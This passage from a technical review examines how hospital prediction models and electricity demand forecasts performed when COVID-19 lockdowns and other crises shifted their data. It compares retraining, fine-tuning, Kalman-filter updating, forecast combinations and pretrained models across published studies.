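When an epidemic changes the mix of patients at a hospital, the hospital can keep its old model or train a new one on data that includes the new patients. At first it has little data on them, and nobody knows how long the change will last. At a university hospital in Munich, the mix of surgical patients changed abruptly in April 2020 and had largely returned to normal within months. A model retrained after the April change did no better in the next wave than the model it replaced.

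### Deaths after surgery in Munich

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) used data from 136,377 operations between June 2014 and October 2021. The models used information available before surgery, such as age, laboratory values and the type of operation, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Between 0.8% and 1.0% of patients died in every period. During the first wave, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases and the median age rose from 56 to 58.

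The researchers trained one model on data up to March 2020, a second on data up to May 2020, which added the first wave, and a third on the whole period. They built each model twice, once with boosted decision trees and once as a neural network. The first wave added only 2,251 patients, about 2% of the second training set.

Because deaths were rare, they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is similar to the average precision in the Southampton study. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.01 here. The table gives the AUROC with its 95% interval, then the AUPR.

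| Tested on | Trees, trained to March 2020 | Trees, trained to May 2020 | Network, trained to March 2020 | Network, trained to May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the training period | 0.951 (0.941–0.962); 0.144 | 0.923 (0.907–0.940); 0.142 | 0.942 (0.921–0.962); 0.187 | 0.877 (0.850–0.905); 0.080 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 (0.871–0.957); 0.074 | no separate score | 0.914 (0.855–0.975); 0.074 | no separate score |
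| June–September 2020 | 0.931 (0.909–0.953); 0.150 | 0.907 (0.870–0.943); 0.052 | 0.907 (0.861–0.953); 0.160 | 0.747 (0.608–0.887); 0.041 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 (0.929–0.959); 0.177 | 0.942 (0.924–0.959); 0.174 | 0.958 (0.945–0.971); 0.193 | 0.912 (0.888–0.935); 0.106 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 (0.927–0.961); 0.118 | 0.937 (0.917–0.958); 0.136 | 0.899 (0.854–0.945); 0.145 | 0.884 (0.838–0.930); 0.073 |

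When trained on the whole period, the trees had an overall AUROC of 0.941 (0.927–0.954) and the network had one of 0.885 (0.862–0.908). These models cannot be compared with the others in a particular wave because there are no separate scores for each period.

Only 22 patients died in the first wave, so the fall in the old models' AUROC is uncertain. The rise in false alarms is more certain because many patients survived. At a fixed threshold, the old tree model wrongly flagged 10.6% of survivors in the first wave, up from 7.3% before the pandemic. It correctly flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, a slightly higher share than before.

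Andonov and colleagues conclude from the results for June to September 2020 that retraining too early can do harm if the change is temporary. The retrained tree model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was only a third of the old model's. But the researchers seem to have tested the two models on partly different patients, and the retrained model on too few deaths for a firm conclusion. Although 61 patients died in those months, the retrained model's other reported scores are consistent with a test set that included only 13 deaths, six of which it predicted.

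The retrained network was also worse on held-out patients from its own training period, about 98% of whom had surgery before the pandemic. A 2% change in the training data is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The researchers chose new settings for each model, and the retrained trees used 275 inputs, down from 587, so some of the difference may come from chance in the fitting. The safer conclusion is that first-wave data did not help in the second wave, when the old and new tree models scored almost the same.

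Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while after an update. This takes few resources and would let a hospital return to the old model if its patient population changed back.

### Changes to training before the pandemic

The same group then looked for ways to make a model more robust before a crisis. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used software to build many models automatically from data on 102,666 operations between June 2014 and December 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 operations from January to March 2020, with 49 deaths, and on the 2,251 operations of the first wave. The table gives averages for the 269 models trained in the ordinary way.

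| Type of model | Number | AUROC, Jan–Mar 2020 | AUROC, first wave | AUPR, validation data from 2014–19 | AUPR, Jan–Mar 2020 | AUPR, first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Boosted trees (GBM) | 32 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 198 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
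| Neural network | 22 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Combinations of these models | 14 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All | 269 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the standard deviations for the two test periods were 0.03 and 0.04 for AUROC, and 0.05 and 0.02 for AUPR. The falls were highly significant in a test that compared each model's scores between the two periods. But all 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so the result shows that the falls were consistent across models for these patients. It provides little evidence of how the models would have performed with another 22 deaths.

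The fall in AUPR also looks larger when measured from the early months of 2020. The average was 0.22 in those months but only 0.12 on the validation data from earlier years. The AUPR in the first wave was about two-thirds lower than in early 2020, but only about 40% lower than on the validation data.

Some of the change in patients had also begun before the first wave. Anaesthetists grade how ill a patient is on a five-point scale. Among graded patients, 19.6% were in the third category in 2014–19, 25.2% in January to March 2020 and 26.2% in the first wave. Part of the increase may reflect better records, since the share of patients without a grade fell from 29.8% to 16.3% before the wave began.

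Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three changes to training, none of which prevented the loss:

- **Weighting by date.** They gave the first of the 2,040 days in the data a weight of 1/2040 and the last a weight of 1. As they describe it, they multiplied the patients' input values by these weights. A 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through the period would then count as 30. The usual method leaves the inputs alone and gives older patients less influence on the fit, so this result says little about the usual method.
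- **Using only recent data.** They trained 272 models on the 11,161 cases from June to December 2019. At the usual death rate, that is only about 90 deaths to learn from. Most of these models had a lower AUPR even before the pandemic.
- **Scaling the inputs.** They subtracted each numerical input's average and divided by its standard deviation. This made models of the same type more alike but no more robust. A decision tree depends mainly on the order of the values, which scaling does not change.

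All three left the models with only data from calm periods. Their failure is consistent with Poudel's argument that no one can tell from such data which kind of crisis is coming, but it is not evidence against retraining on data from pandemic patients.

The best models in the first wave mostly used different inputs from the best models before it. The researchers take this as a sign of concept shift, which is possible, but picking the best of many models using data with only 22 deaths would often favour different inputs by chance.

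### COVID-19 diagnosis from blood tests

A model for a new disease has no calm-period version to fall back on. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) evaluated six types of model that used routine blood tests from a hospital in Linz, Austria, to predict whether a patient would test positive for COVID-19. The data covered 9,014 cases from 2020, of which 1,037 were positive, and 70,870 from 2019, all of which the researchers counted as negative.

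| Task and evaluation | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis: random split of all patients from 2019 and 2020 | 0.965 |
| Diagnosis: random split, tested only on patients from 2020 | 0.917 |
| Diagnosis: trained up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 0.814 |
| Death among positive patients: random split | 0.881 |
| Death among positive patients: trained up to October, tested on November and December | 0.857 |

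The first drop in the diagnosis scores does not show that the model got worse over time, because the two tests used different kinds of negative patients. Most of those in the first test came from 2019, when nobody suspected them of having COVID-19. Those in the second had been tested for COVID-19, perhaps often because they had symptoms like those of the positive patients, and were harder to tell apart from them.

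The second drop, of about 0.10, comes from testing on later patients. Roland and colleagues attribute it to a shift over time, but the amount of training data also changed. There were 291 positive cases before November and 785 in November and December, so a random split gave the models many more positive examples to train on, including some from the same weeks as the test patients. A fairer comparison would have cut the random training set to the same number of positive cases as the time-based one.

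All six types of model scored lower on diagnosis when the data was split by date than when it was split at random. Five of the six also scored lower on predicting death, but the drops were small and the data contained only 118 deaths.

Frequent retraining recovered some of the loss. The researchers also gave recent patients more influence on the fit. They chose the weights that performed best from May to October, which were 0.01 for patients from 2019, 3 for those from the latest month and 2 for those from the month before. The weighting raised the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.850 in those months, but only from 0.800 to 0.812 in November and December. The later gain was statistically significant but small compared with the drop of 0.10.

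Even a recent test could give a misleading estimate of a model's performance. The researchers trained a model on data up to October, measured its AUROC on November's patients and then applied it in December. The AUROC differed significantly between the two months. Zhou and colleagues cite a possible reason from American data, in which the ages of COVID-19 patients shifted throughout the pandemic. Training data from the pandemic may therefore combine several distinct periods.

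### Repeated retraining of a sepsis model

More data and a longer period allow a better test of regular updates. In one simulation, researchers used 112,972 patient visits to four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022 to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead. They kept one set of boosted trees unchanged and retrained another on all the old and new data after each batch of several thousand visits. In the first scenario a batch covered about two months. The final AUROCs were:

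| Scenario | Unchanged model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Major event: updates from July 2020 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Covariate shift: updates from January 2021 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Concept shift: new definition of sepsis from January 2021, all old cases relabelled | 0.852 | 0.877 |

Retraining helped most in the major-event scenario, where the unchanged model was trained on 49,409 visits, compared with 74,426 in the other two scenarios. The retrained models kept receiving both more and newer data, so the gain from retraining does not measure the effect of the pandemic alone. The researchers also included first-wave data when training the unchanged model in the first scenario, because they needed enough data. The covariate-shift scenario took place in 2021, which was not a calm year for hospitals either.

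To simulate concept shift, the researchers switched from one official definition of sepsis to a later one. When they added newly labelled patients to a training set that still used the old labels, the retrained model did worse than the unchanged one for most of the simulation. Applying the new definition to every old record fixed this. Hospitals can use this fix when a definition changes, but it doesn't help when the disease itself changes.

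Rajan and colleagues similarly warned against pooling mortgage loans from periods when the same credit score meant different things. But when the sepsis researchers dropped the earliest patients from the training data as new ones arrived, it made no notable difference. Old data seem to do little harm as long as their labels still mean the same thing.

The researchers conclude that updates every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, are probably enough, but they chose the batch sizes arbitrarily and did not compare a range of schedules. They also updated a neural network by training only its last layers on each new batch. The results were mixed, and in the covariate-shift scenario the updated network ranked patients less accurately than the unchanged one.

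### Separate models for different types of hospital

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise between one shared model and many separate ones. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Their model, a recurrent neural network, processed each patient's measurements in chronological order to predict death in hospital within two weeks.

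A model trained at the academic hospitals transferred well to the community hospitals, but not the other way round. The researchers then trained models on data from one type of hospital or from all seven hospitals. They *fine-tuned* some of these models, meaning they trained each one further on data from the hospital that would use it, changing only the last layer of the network.

Training on all seven hospitals raised the community hospitals' AUROC by 0.04 (SD 0.04), while training first on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 (SD 0.03). AUPR rose by 0.06 either way. The specialised model's advantage over the pooled one is therefore small and uncertain. Fine-tuning a model for the right type of hospital improved performance at every hospital except one, which did best with a model that left out one other hospital. The patients at those two hospitals differed most in a group of diagnoses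 made up largely of palliative care.

This supports using separate models only when they keep what they have in common. A network of this size has roughly 245,000 weights in its recurrent layers, if built in the usual way, and about 130 in its last layer. Fine-tuning the last layer therefore needs far fewer local patients than training a new network, which requires estimating all the weights again.

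The last layer may not be enough if the patients differ a great deal. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* started with a model trained on MIMIC, a public collection of American intensive-care records, and applied it in Amsterdam:

| Version of the model | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.489 |
| Only the final layers retrained | 0.926 |
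| The whole model retrained, starting from the old weights | 0.974 |

These scores are for predictions made close to the outcome, when death is easier to predict. Even so, the unchanged model did no better than guessing. The part that processes measurements over time needed the most adjustment.

Both studies divide patients by hospital, not by period. A doctor always knows which hospital a patient is in, but may not know that a new epidemic has begun or whether it resembles the last one. Hospitals also collect patient data all year, while a wave may end before there have been enough deaths to train a model on. These results therefore do not show that fine-tuning a general model on crisis patients would work, although the idea is reasonable.

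Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its earlier task, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In Toronto, fine-tuning on more and more community-hospital patients steadily worsened results for academic hospitals. Thakur, Wang and colleagues (2023) judge in *Mode Connections For Clinical Incremental Learning* that even the most sophisticated methods for avoiding this forgetting are not yet good enough for clinical use. A hospital that fine-tunes its model in an epidemic should therefore keep the original for when ordinary patients return.

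Subasri and colleagues also tested updates over time, from March 2019 to August 2020. They compared the model's recent predictions with those for earlier patients and updated the model when the two differed significantly. This comparison does not require waiting for patients' outcomes. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, but not for the pandemic period as a whole. Updating the model when a shift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals.

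The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing. The same type of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses, so the 0.44 may well be a misprint.

### Pandemic-only training and pretrained models

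To find out whether a hospital should train a model on pandemic patients alone, researchers would need to compare it with one trained on pre-pandemic and pandemic patients together, testing both on the same later patients. Several studies compare models trained on different periods but do not include one trained on the combined data.

*An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality* used the records of 298,292 people to predict death from COVID-19. Logistic regressions tested on 2021 data had an AUROC of 0.949 when trained on 2021 data and 0.945 when trained on 2020 data. But the 2020 model identified 77% of deaths, compared with 87% for the 2021 model. It also raised fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the difference without retraining. A random forest trained on 2020 data identified almost the same share of deaths as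 one trained on 2021 data.

Outside hospitals, *Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* (2026) used an American household survey to predict which people would have trouble with health-care costs. A model trained on 2019 data had an AUROC of 0.846 on 2021 data, compared with 0.862 for one trained on 2021 data. Training on newer data helped, but the relationships found in the 2019 data mostly still held.

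The choice is harder when the number of patients changes. *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* forecast weekly hospital cases of enterovirus, a common childhood infection, in Taiwan. A model trained on data from 2008–18 overestimated cases by 2% in 2019. Its average overestimate was 24% for 2019–23 and 40% for 2019–24. These figures imply that it predicted about 207 cases a week in 2024, when the actual number was about 109. Enterovirus cases, unlike the surgical patients in Munich, had not returned to their old pattern.

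A model trained only on data from 2023 onwards overestimated cases by 8%, but it had just 91 weeks of training data and 11 weeks of test data. It explained 22% of the week-to-week variation in its test period, compared with 84% for the old model in 2019. The test periods differ, so these percentages do not show that the new model was worse. Its average percentage error was 17%, about the same as the old model's 18% in 2019.

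*Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) took models trained on data from before COVID-19 and tested them on data from after the pandemic. Their errors grew considerably for every shift except the night shift. The researchers did not retrain the models because they had only one year of post-pandemic data, which they considered too little.

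Pretraining on health records might reduce this shortage. A *pretrained* or *foundation* model first learns general patterns from many patients' records, and a hospital then adapts it to a particular prediction using fewer examples. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) trains such a model on MIMIC and tests it on records from the University of Chicago's hospital, keeping 90% of the Chicago patients for the test. This can show whether the model transfers between hospitals, but not whether it would lose less accuracy than an ordinary one in an epidemic. MIMIC's dates are randomised, so sorting its patients by date does not separate earlier years from later ones. A test for crises would need records with real dates and a model pretrained only on those from before the epidemic. That model and an ordinary one would then both be adapted using the same small set of new patients.

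## Electricity demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

A grid operator can measure its forecast error every day, while a hospital may wait months for enough outcomes to retrain a model. In the first month of the French lockdown of 2020, the average error of a standard demand forecast rose from 1.4% to 4.8%. Methods that updated with each new day's data reduced it to about 2.7%. They had time to adapt because the lockdown lasted for weeks, but many emergencies end sooner.

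### Forecasting a day ahead

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at any moment, because storage is still small compared with demand. Some stations need hours to start, so operators arrange most of the supply the day before. At PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in parts of the eastern United States, generators offer power for each hour of the next day, and utilities bid for the amount they expect their customers to use. PJM then accepts the cheapest offers that meet this demand (Brewer, 2020, *The Economic Costs of Forecasting Errors in the PJM Interconnection*).

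If the forecast is too low, PJM must buy the shortfall later at a higher price. If it is too high, PJM buys too much, which raises the day-ahead price. *Electricity Markets Under Lockdown* (Benatia, 2020) also lists the cost of starting unneeded power stations and of keeping others running in reserve unnecessarily.

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, forecasts demand with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up the separate effects of several inputs:

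**demand = effect of the weekday + effect of temperature + effect of the time of year + … + random error**

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, built a model at EDF that represents the effect of a numerical input as a smooth curve, so predicted demand can rise on both very cold and very hot days. They fitted a separate version for each of the 48 half-hours in a day, using national data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs also included demand at the same time on the previous day and a week earlier.

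A model that is not retrained can follow a change in demand better if its inputs include the previous day's demand, but the weight it gives that input depends on the day of the week. Suppose Monday's demand is usually 1.2 times Sunday's. If demand on a Sunday in lockdown is 45 gigawatts (GW), the model forecasts 54 GW for Monday, but actual demand might be only 46 GW because offices stay shut. In France, the daily pattern of demand came to resemble a Saturday's all week. This is a clear case of concept shift, because the relationship between the day of the week and demand changed.

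The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand. A dash means the method makes sense only once a lockdown has begun.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, daily drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, daily drift and break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
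| Fine-tuning on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Correction from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Obst and colleagues used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so an operator's errors would probably have been somewhat larger in all three periods.

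### Daily updates with a Kalman filter

A few days of lockdown data are not enough to re-estimate every curve in the model, so Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each curve and multiplied it by a coefficient that could change. They then had about ten coefficients to re-estimate for each half-hour of the day.

A *Kalman filter* is a procedure for updating such coefficients after each observation. It keeps an estimate of each coefficient and a measure of its uncertainty. When a forecast is wrong, the filter attributes part of the error to the coefficient estimates and the rest to random variation. The more uncertain the estimates are, the more the filter changes them.

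With a single coefficient that multiplies the old model's whole forecast, the calculation is short. Call the old forecast m, the variance of the coefficient P and the variance of the random daily error σ². Then

share of the error to correct = m²P ÷ (m²P + σ²)

**new coefficient = old coefficient + share × (actual demand − forecast) ÷ m**

Suppose the old model forecasts 50 GW, the coefficient is 1 and actual demand is 45 GW. If P is 0.0016 and σ² is 1, then m²P is 4 and the share is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The coefficient becomes 1 + 0.8 × (−5 ÷ 50) = 0.92. If the old model forecasts 50 GW again the next day, the updated forecast is 46 GW.

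Each observation also reduces the filter's uncertainty, P. Here P falls by 80%, to 0.00032, so the next update corrects only 44% of the remaining error. After years of ordinary days, P might be 0.00004. The filter would then correct only 9% of the same 5 GW error, and the next forecast would be 49.5 GW. This is roughly what happened to the version of the filter that assumed constant coefficients. It had processed so much data from calm periods that its error in the first month of lockdown, 4.81%, was almost the same as the fixed model's.

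There are two ways to keep the filter responsive. The first assumes that the coefficients drift a little every day, which adds a small amount to P before each update. This reduced the error in the first month to 3.66%, and the error before the lockdown from 1.38% to 1.26%. The second adds a large amount to P on the day of a known break. With both changes, the error was 2.73% in the first month and 1.62% in the next seven weeks.

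Someone has to specify the date of the break, but this is easy for a lockdown because the government announces it. An operator does not have to wait for an indicator to cross a threshold, as an investor watching market volatility does. With a little hindsight, Obst and colleagues set the break on 16 March because people's behaviour had already changed, although the lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March.

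### Fine-tuning and the lockdown in Italy

The Kalman filter could stretch or shrink the old curves but not change their shape. Obst and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which can adjust every coefficient in the model. Each day they started from the coefficients learned before the lockdown and adjusted them in a fixed number of small steps, usually between 50 and 100, to reduce the error on the lockdown data so far. Limiting the steps keeps a coefficient near its old value unless moving it greatly reduces that error.

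Only the weights on past demand changed much. Those on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for Saturday, so the model no longer predicted a jump after the weekend and a drop after Friday. Its errors were close to those of the Kalman filter with a break, so the extra flexibility made little difference to accuracy.

Both methods need some French lockdown data, and on the first day there was none. But Italy had gone into lockdown a week earlier. The researchers used it in four steps:

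1. They fitted a similar additive model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019.
2. They fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February 2020 onwards.
3. They recorded how much each coefficient had changed.
4. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added them to the French model.

The Italian correction improved the French forecasts most at the start of the lockdown. On 16 and 17 March, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the fixed model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the correction's average error was 6.09%, almost twice the fixed model's. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data removed the problem.

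Data from Italy's lockdown helped forecast electricity demand in another lockdown, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The two lockdowns had the same cause, began a week apart and closed the same kinds of business. Even so, the data became misleading within a few weeks.

### A weighted combination of forecasts

An operator does not know which of these methods will work best in a given week. Obst and colleagues therefore combined up to 12 forecasts in a weighted average and updated the weights as results came in, giving more weight to forecasts that had recently improved the average.

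One of the 12 was the old model's forecast with every day treated as a Saturday. This was the closest the study came to a separate lockdown model built from old data, and on its own it was less accurate than the fixed model. It forecast too little demand, probably because the Saturday formula predicts a drop from a busy Friday, but in lockdown demand was already low the day before.

Although the Saturday forecast was poor on its own, adding it reduced the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, the lowest of any method. The other forecasts were mostly too high then and the Saturday forecast was too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. For example, if demand is 50 GW, a forecast of 52 GW with a weight of two-thirds and one of 46 GW with a weight of one-third average exactly 50 GW. After mid-April the other forecasts had lost most of their upward bias, and including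 the Saturday forecast made the combination slightly worse.

Even the best combination had about twice its pre-lockdown error in the first month of lockdown. The researchers also designed and tested all these methods on a single lockdown whose course they already knew, so the settings might have worked less well in the next one.

### PJM and New York

Brewer compared electricity demand in the area served by the grid operator PJM during each hour of early 2020 with demand in an hour from earlier years that had the most similar weather, at the same time of day and on the same weekday. From 1 March to 7 April, demand was 10.6% lower than the comparison for January and February implied. PJM's average forecast error rose to about 3%. March had the fourth-highest error of any month since January 2014, and April was on course to have the highest.

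A forecast that missed the whole fall in demand would have been about 12% too high (10.6 ÷ 89.4), so PJM's forecast must have captured much of it. The forecast already combined several methods, including three neural networks. People still used electricity at nearly the same times of day, which should have made the correction fairly simple. But the figures showed no improvement in the first week of April, when Brewer's data end.

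The forecast errors probably cost little because demand is low in spring. PJM's errors in March 2020 were only the 23rd largest out of 76 months when measured in total megawatt-hours. Brewer warned that similar percentage errors would cost more in summer.

New York's demand forecasts worsened when the lockdown began, then partly recovered within weeks. Benatia estimates that demand fell by about 7.5% across the state and 12% in New York City. The typical error of the grid operator's day-ahead forecast more than doubled, from 326 MW in the week the schools closed to 695 MW in the first week of lockdown, then fell to 579 MW by the third. The operator had to make some of the forecast adjustments by hand. But the typical error over a random sample of hours from 2013 to early 2020 was 666 MW, so even the worst of these weeks was close to the year-round norm. Benatia also found no significant rise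 in the price of the reserve services that cover forecast errors.

### Repeated lockdowns in Melbourne

Melbourne had two long lockdowns in 2020, so its data can be used to test whether a model benefits from having seen an earlier lockdown. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) used hourly electricity data from 13 groups of buildings in and around the city centre. They trained each model on the first three months of data, then either left it unchanged or used *online learning*, which updates the model with one small training step after every new observation.

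Online learning can overwrite what a model learned earlier. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, also affects hospital models. *Continual learning* tries to prevent it. The researchers used a neural network called FSNet (Fast and Slow Network), which stores its past adjustments. When the latest data require a sharp change of direction, FSNet retrieves the stored adjustments most similar to the current one and combines them with it.

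The study gives full results for one group of buildings, with an average demand of 160 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour. The table shows the average error in kWh. N-BEATS is another neural network for forecasting.

| Method | Before | First lockdown | Between | Second lockdown | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet, continual learning | 5.3 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| N-BEATS, online learning | 7.0 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
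| N-BEATS, fixed | 11.7 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 73.4 | 53.6 |
| Same hour last week | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

The fixed network did worse in the first lockdown than repeating the previous week's figures. But these buildings are an unusual lockdown case. Some other fixed models had average errors above 230 kWh there, more than the buildings' average demand over the whole record. Errors that large are hard to explain unless demand had risen far above its earlier level, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

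In nine of the 13 groups, the best method had its largest error before the first lockdown. Prabowo and colleagues conclude that demand was easier to forecast during lockdowns, as long as the model kept learning, because it varied less. Part of the effect comes from measuring errors in kWh, which tend to be smaller when offices are empty and use less electricity.

In the ten groups where FSNet and ordinary online learning were the best two methods, FSNet's error was on average 29% lower in the first lockdown and 31% lower in the second. If its memory of the first lockdown had helped in the second, this lead should have grown. It barely did, so there is little sign that FSNet's consistent advantage came from this memory.

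The fixed models were also trained on a short period of data, so adaptation looks better against them than it would against a utility's usual model, which has years of data. An earlier paper on day-ahead forecasts for four groups of buildings gives an idea of the size of this effect. In *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that before the pandemic, FSNet's error was 2.3 to 3.7 times as large without continual learning as with it. After the first lockdown began, it was 3.2 to 5.6 times as large. Much of the benefit of adapting was therefore present before the pandemic.

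The researchers also gave the models pedestrian counts from street sensors, which register a lockdown as soon as people stay at home. The counts were part of the best model for only five of the 13 groups, where they usually reduced FSNet's error by 3% to 23%. For the other groups, the 40 or so extra inputs may have led the model to fit chance patterns.

### A three-day emergency in Texas

Learning from recent errors takes time. The typical error of the Kalman filter with a break was 11% lower than the fixed model's on the first two days of the French lockdown, 36% lower over the first month and 51% lower over the following seven weeks. If the lockdown had ended after three days, the filter would have reduced errors only a little and would then have had to reverse its adjustments.

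During a severe cold spell in February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. The cuts lasted just over 70 hours. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to the official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

The inquiry compares forecasts of peak demand on 15 February with an estimate of the actual peak. Estimated peak demand in Texas was 76,819 MW, well above the previous winter record of 65,915 MW, set in January 2018. The cold also affected MISO South, a neighbouring part of the grid.

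| Forecast made | Error in Texas | Error in MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | −8.95% | −17.87% |
| Four days ahead | −4.60% | −15.16% |
| Three days ahead | −4.12% | −12.54% |
| Two days ahead | −0.36% | −5.68% |
| One day ahead | −0.05% | −1.17% |

Five days ahead, the Texas forecast of the day's peak demand was almost 6,900 MW too low. By the day before, it was only about 40 MW too low, although demand was about to set a Texas winter record. The forecast most likely improved because weather forecasts became more accurate as the storm approached. ERCOT had also switched from one demand model for the whole day to different models for different hours. Errors outside the peak may have been larger.

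An adaptive demand model could hardly have improved on that next-day forecast, and the main failure was in supply. From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, mostly because equipment had frozen or gas had run short. FERC and NERC found that power station owners had been too optimistic about how their units would perform in the cold. There were earlier cold spells to learn from, but the worst of them, in 2011, had caused less than a quarter as many unplanned outages across the affected region.

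Daily updating might even have made forecasts worse. While customers were cut off, meters recorded less electricity than people wanted to use. A Kalman filter would have treated the shortfall as a fall in demand and lowered the next forecast, unless someone had first added the unmet demand back into the data. American lenders' records had a similar flaw in 2020, when borrowers who had stopped paying still appeared up to date.

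### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained models now exist for time series as well as for health records. The time-series models are trained on data from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. In principle, they could cope better with a sudden change because their training data includes many kinds of change from other fields, but most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary conditions.

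The best pretrained models forecast electricity demand well. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested day-ahead forecasts on three North American data sets. Using past data alone, the pretrained model Chronos-2 had an average error of 2.7% in California, or 2.6% after fine-tuning. The best network trained only on Californian data, TimesNet, had an error of 3.1%. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports larger errors, from 7.7% to over 14%, for solar, wind and demand forecasts without further training, and describes them as far too high for running a grid.

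Kaljevic and colleagues also gave the models information about the next day, such as its temperature, and added varying amounts of noise to it. With exact information, the fine-tuned Chronos-2 was again the best in California, with an error of 2.1% against 2.4% for TimesNet. With the most noise, its error in New England was 7.3%, against 5.2% for TimesNet. This sensitivity to noise matters in storms, when temperature forecasts may be several degrees out, but is less relevant to lockdowns, when people's behaviour changes and weather forecasts remain accurate. None of the three data sets includes 2020. One ends in 2019, another begins in 2021 and the third covers 1987 to 1991.

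*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted artificial faults into the recent history that models use to make a forecast. Some faults were brief disturbances, and others imitated a switch to a new regime in which sensors also drop out. The three pretrained models were among the more accurate on clean data, but their errors grew the most under the second kind of fault. The median increase was 87,000% for one of them, TimesFM, and 9% for a much older type of recurrent network.

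The older network would not necessarily be better in a lockdown. The experiment corrupted only the history and left the future demand unchanged, so a model did well if it largely ignored the apparent change. In March 2020 the change was real and demand stayed low, so a model that ignored it would have kept overestimating demand. The results are a good reason to check for faulty meters before using a pretrained model, but they are little evidence of how well it follows a real shift in demand.

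Two other studies suggest that the French remedies may work elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) marked the point where a regime had changed, much as Obst and colleagues gave the Kalman filter the date of the lockdown. This improved a pretrained model's forecasts of infectious diseases and financial series without retraining. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) found that combining Chronos-2 with a specialised price model worked better than using either alone, both during price spikes and at other times. That result may not apply to lockdowns, however, because a price spike can last only an hour, while a lockdown changes demand for weeks.

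Pretrained models are difficult to test on the 2020 lockdowns because their training data may already include that year. Zhao and colleagues note that such training data often overlaps with the public data sets that researchers use for testing. A model trained on the demand figures for April 2020 could appear to adapt to the lockdowns when it is partly reproducing memorized data.

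## AI weather models and the strongest storms

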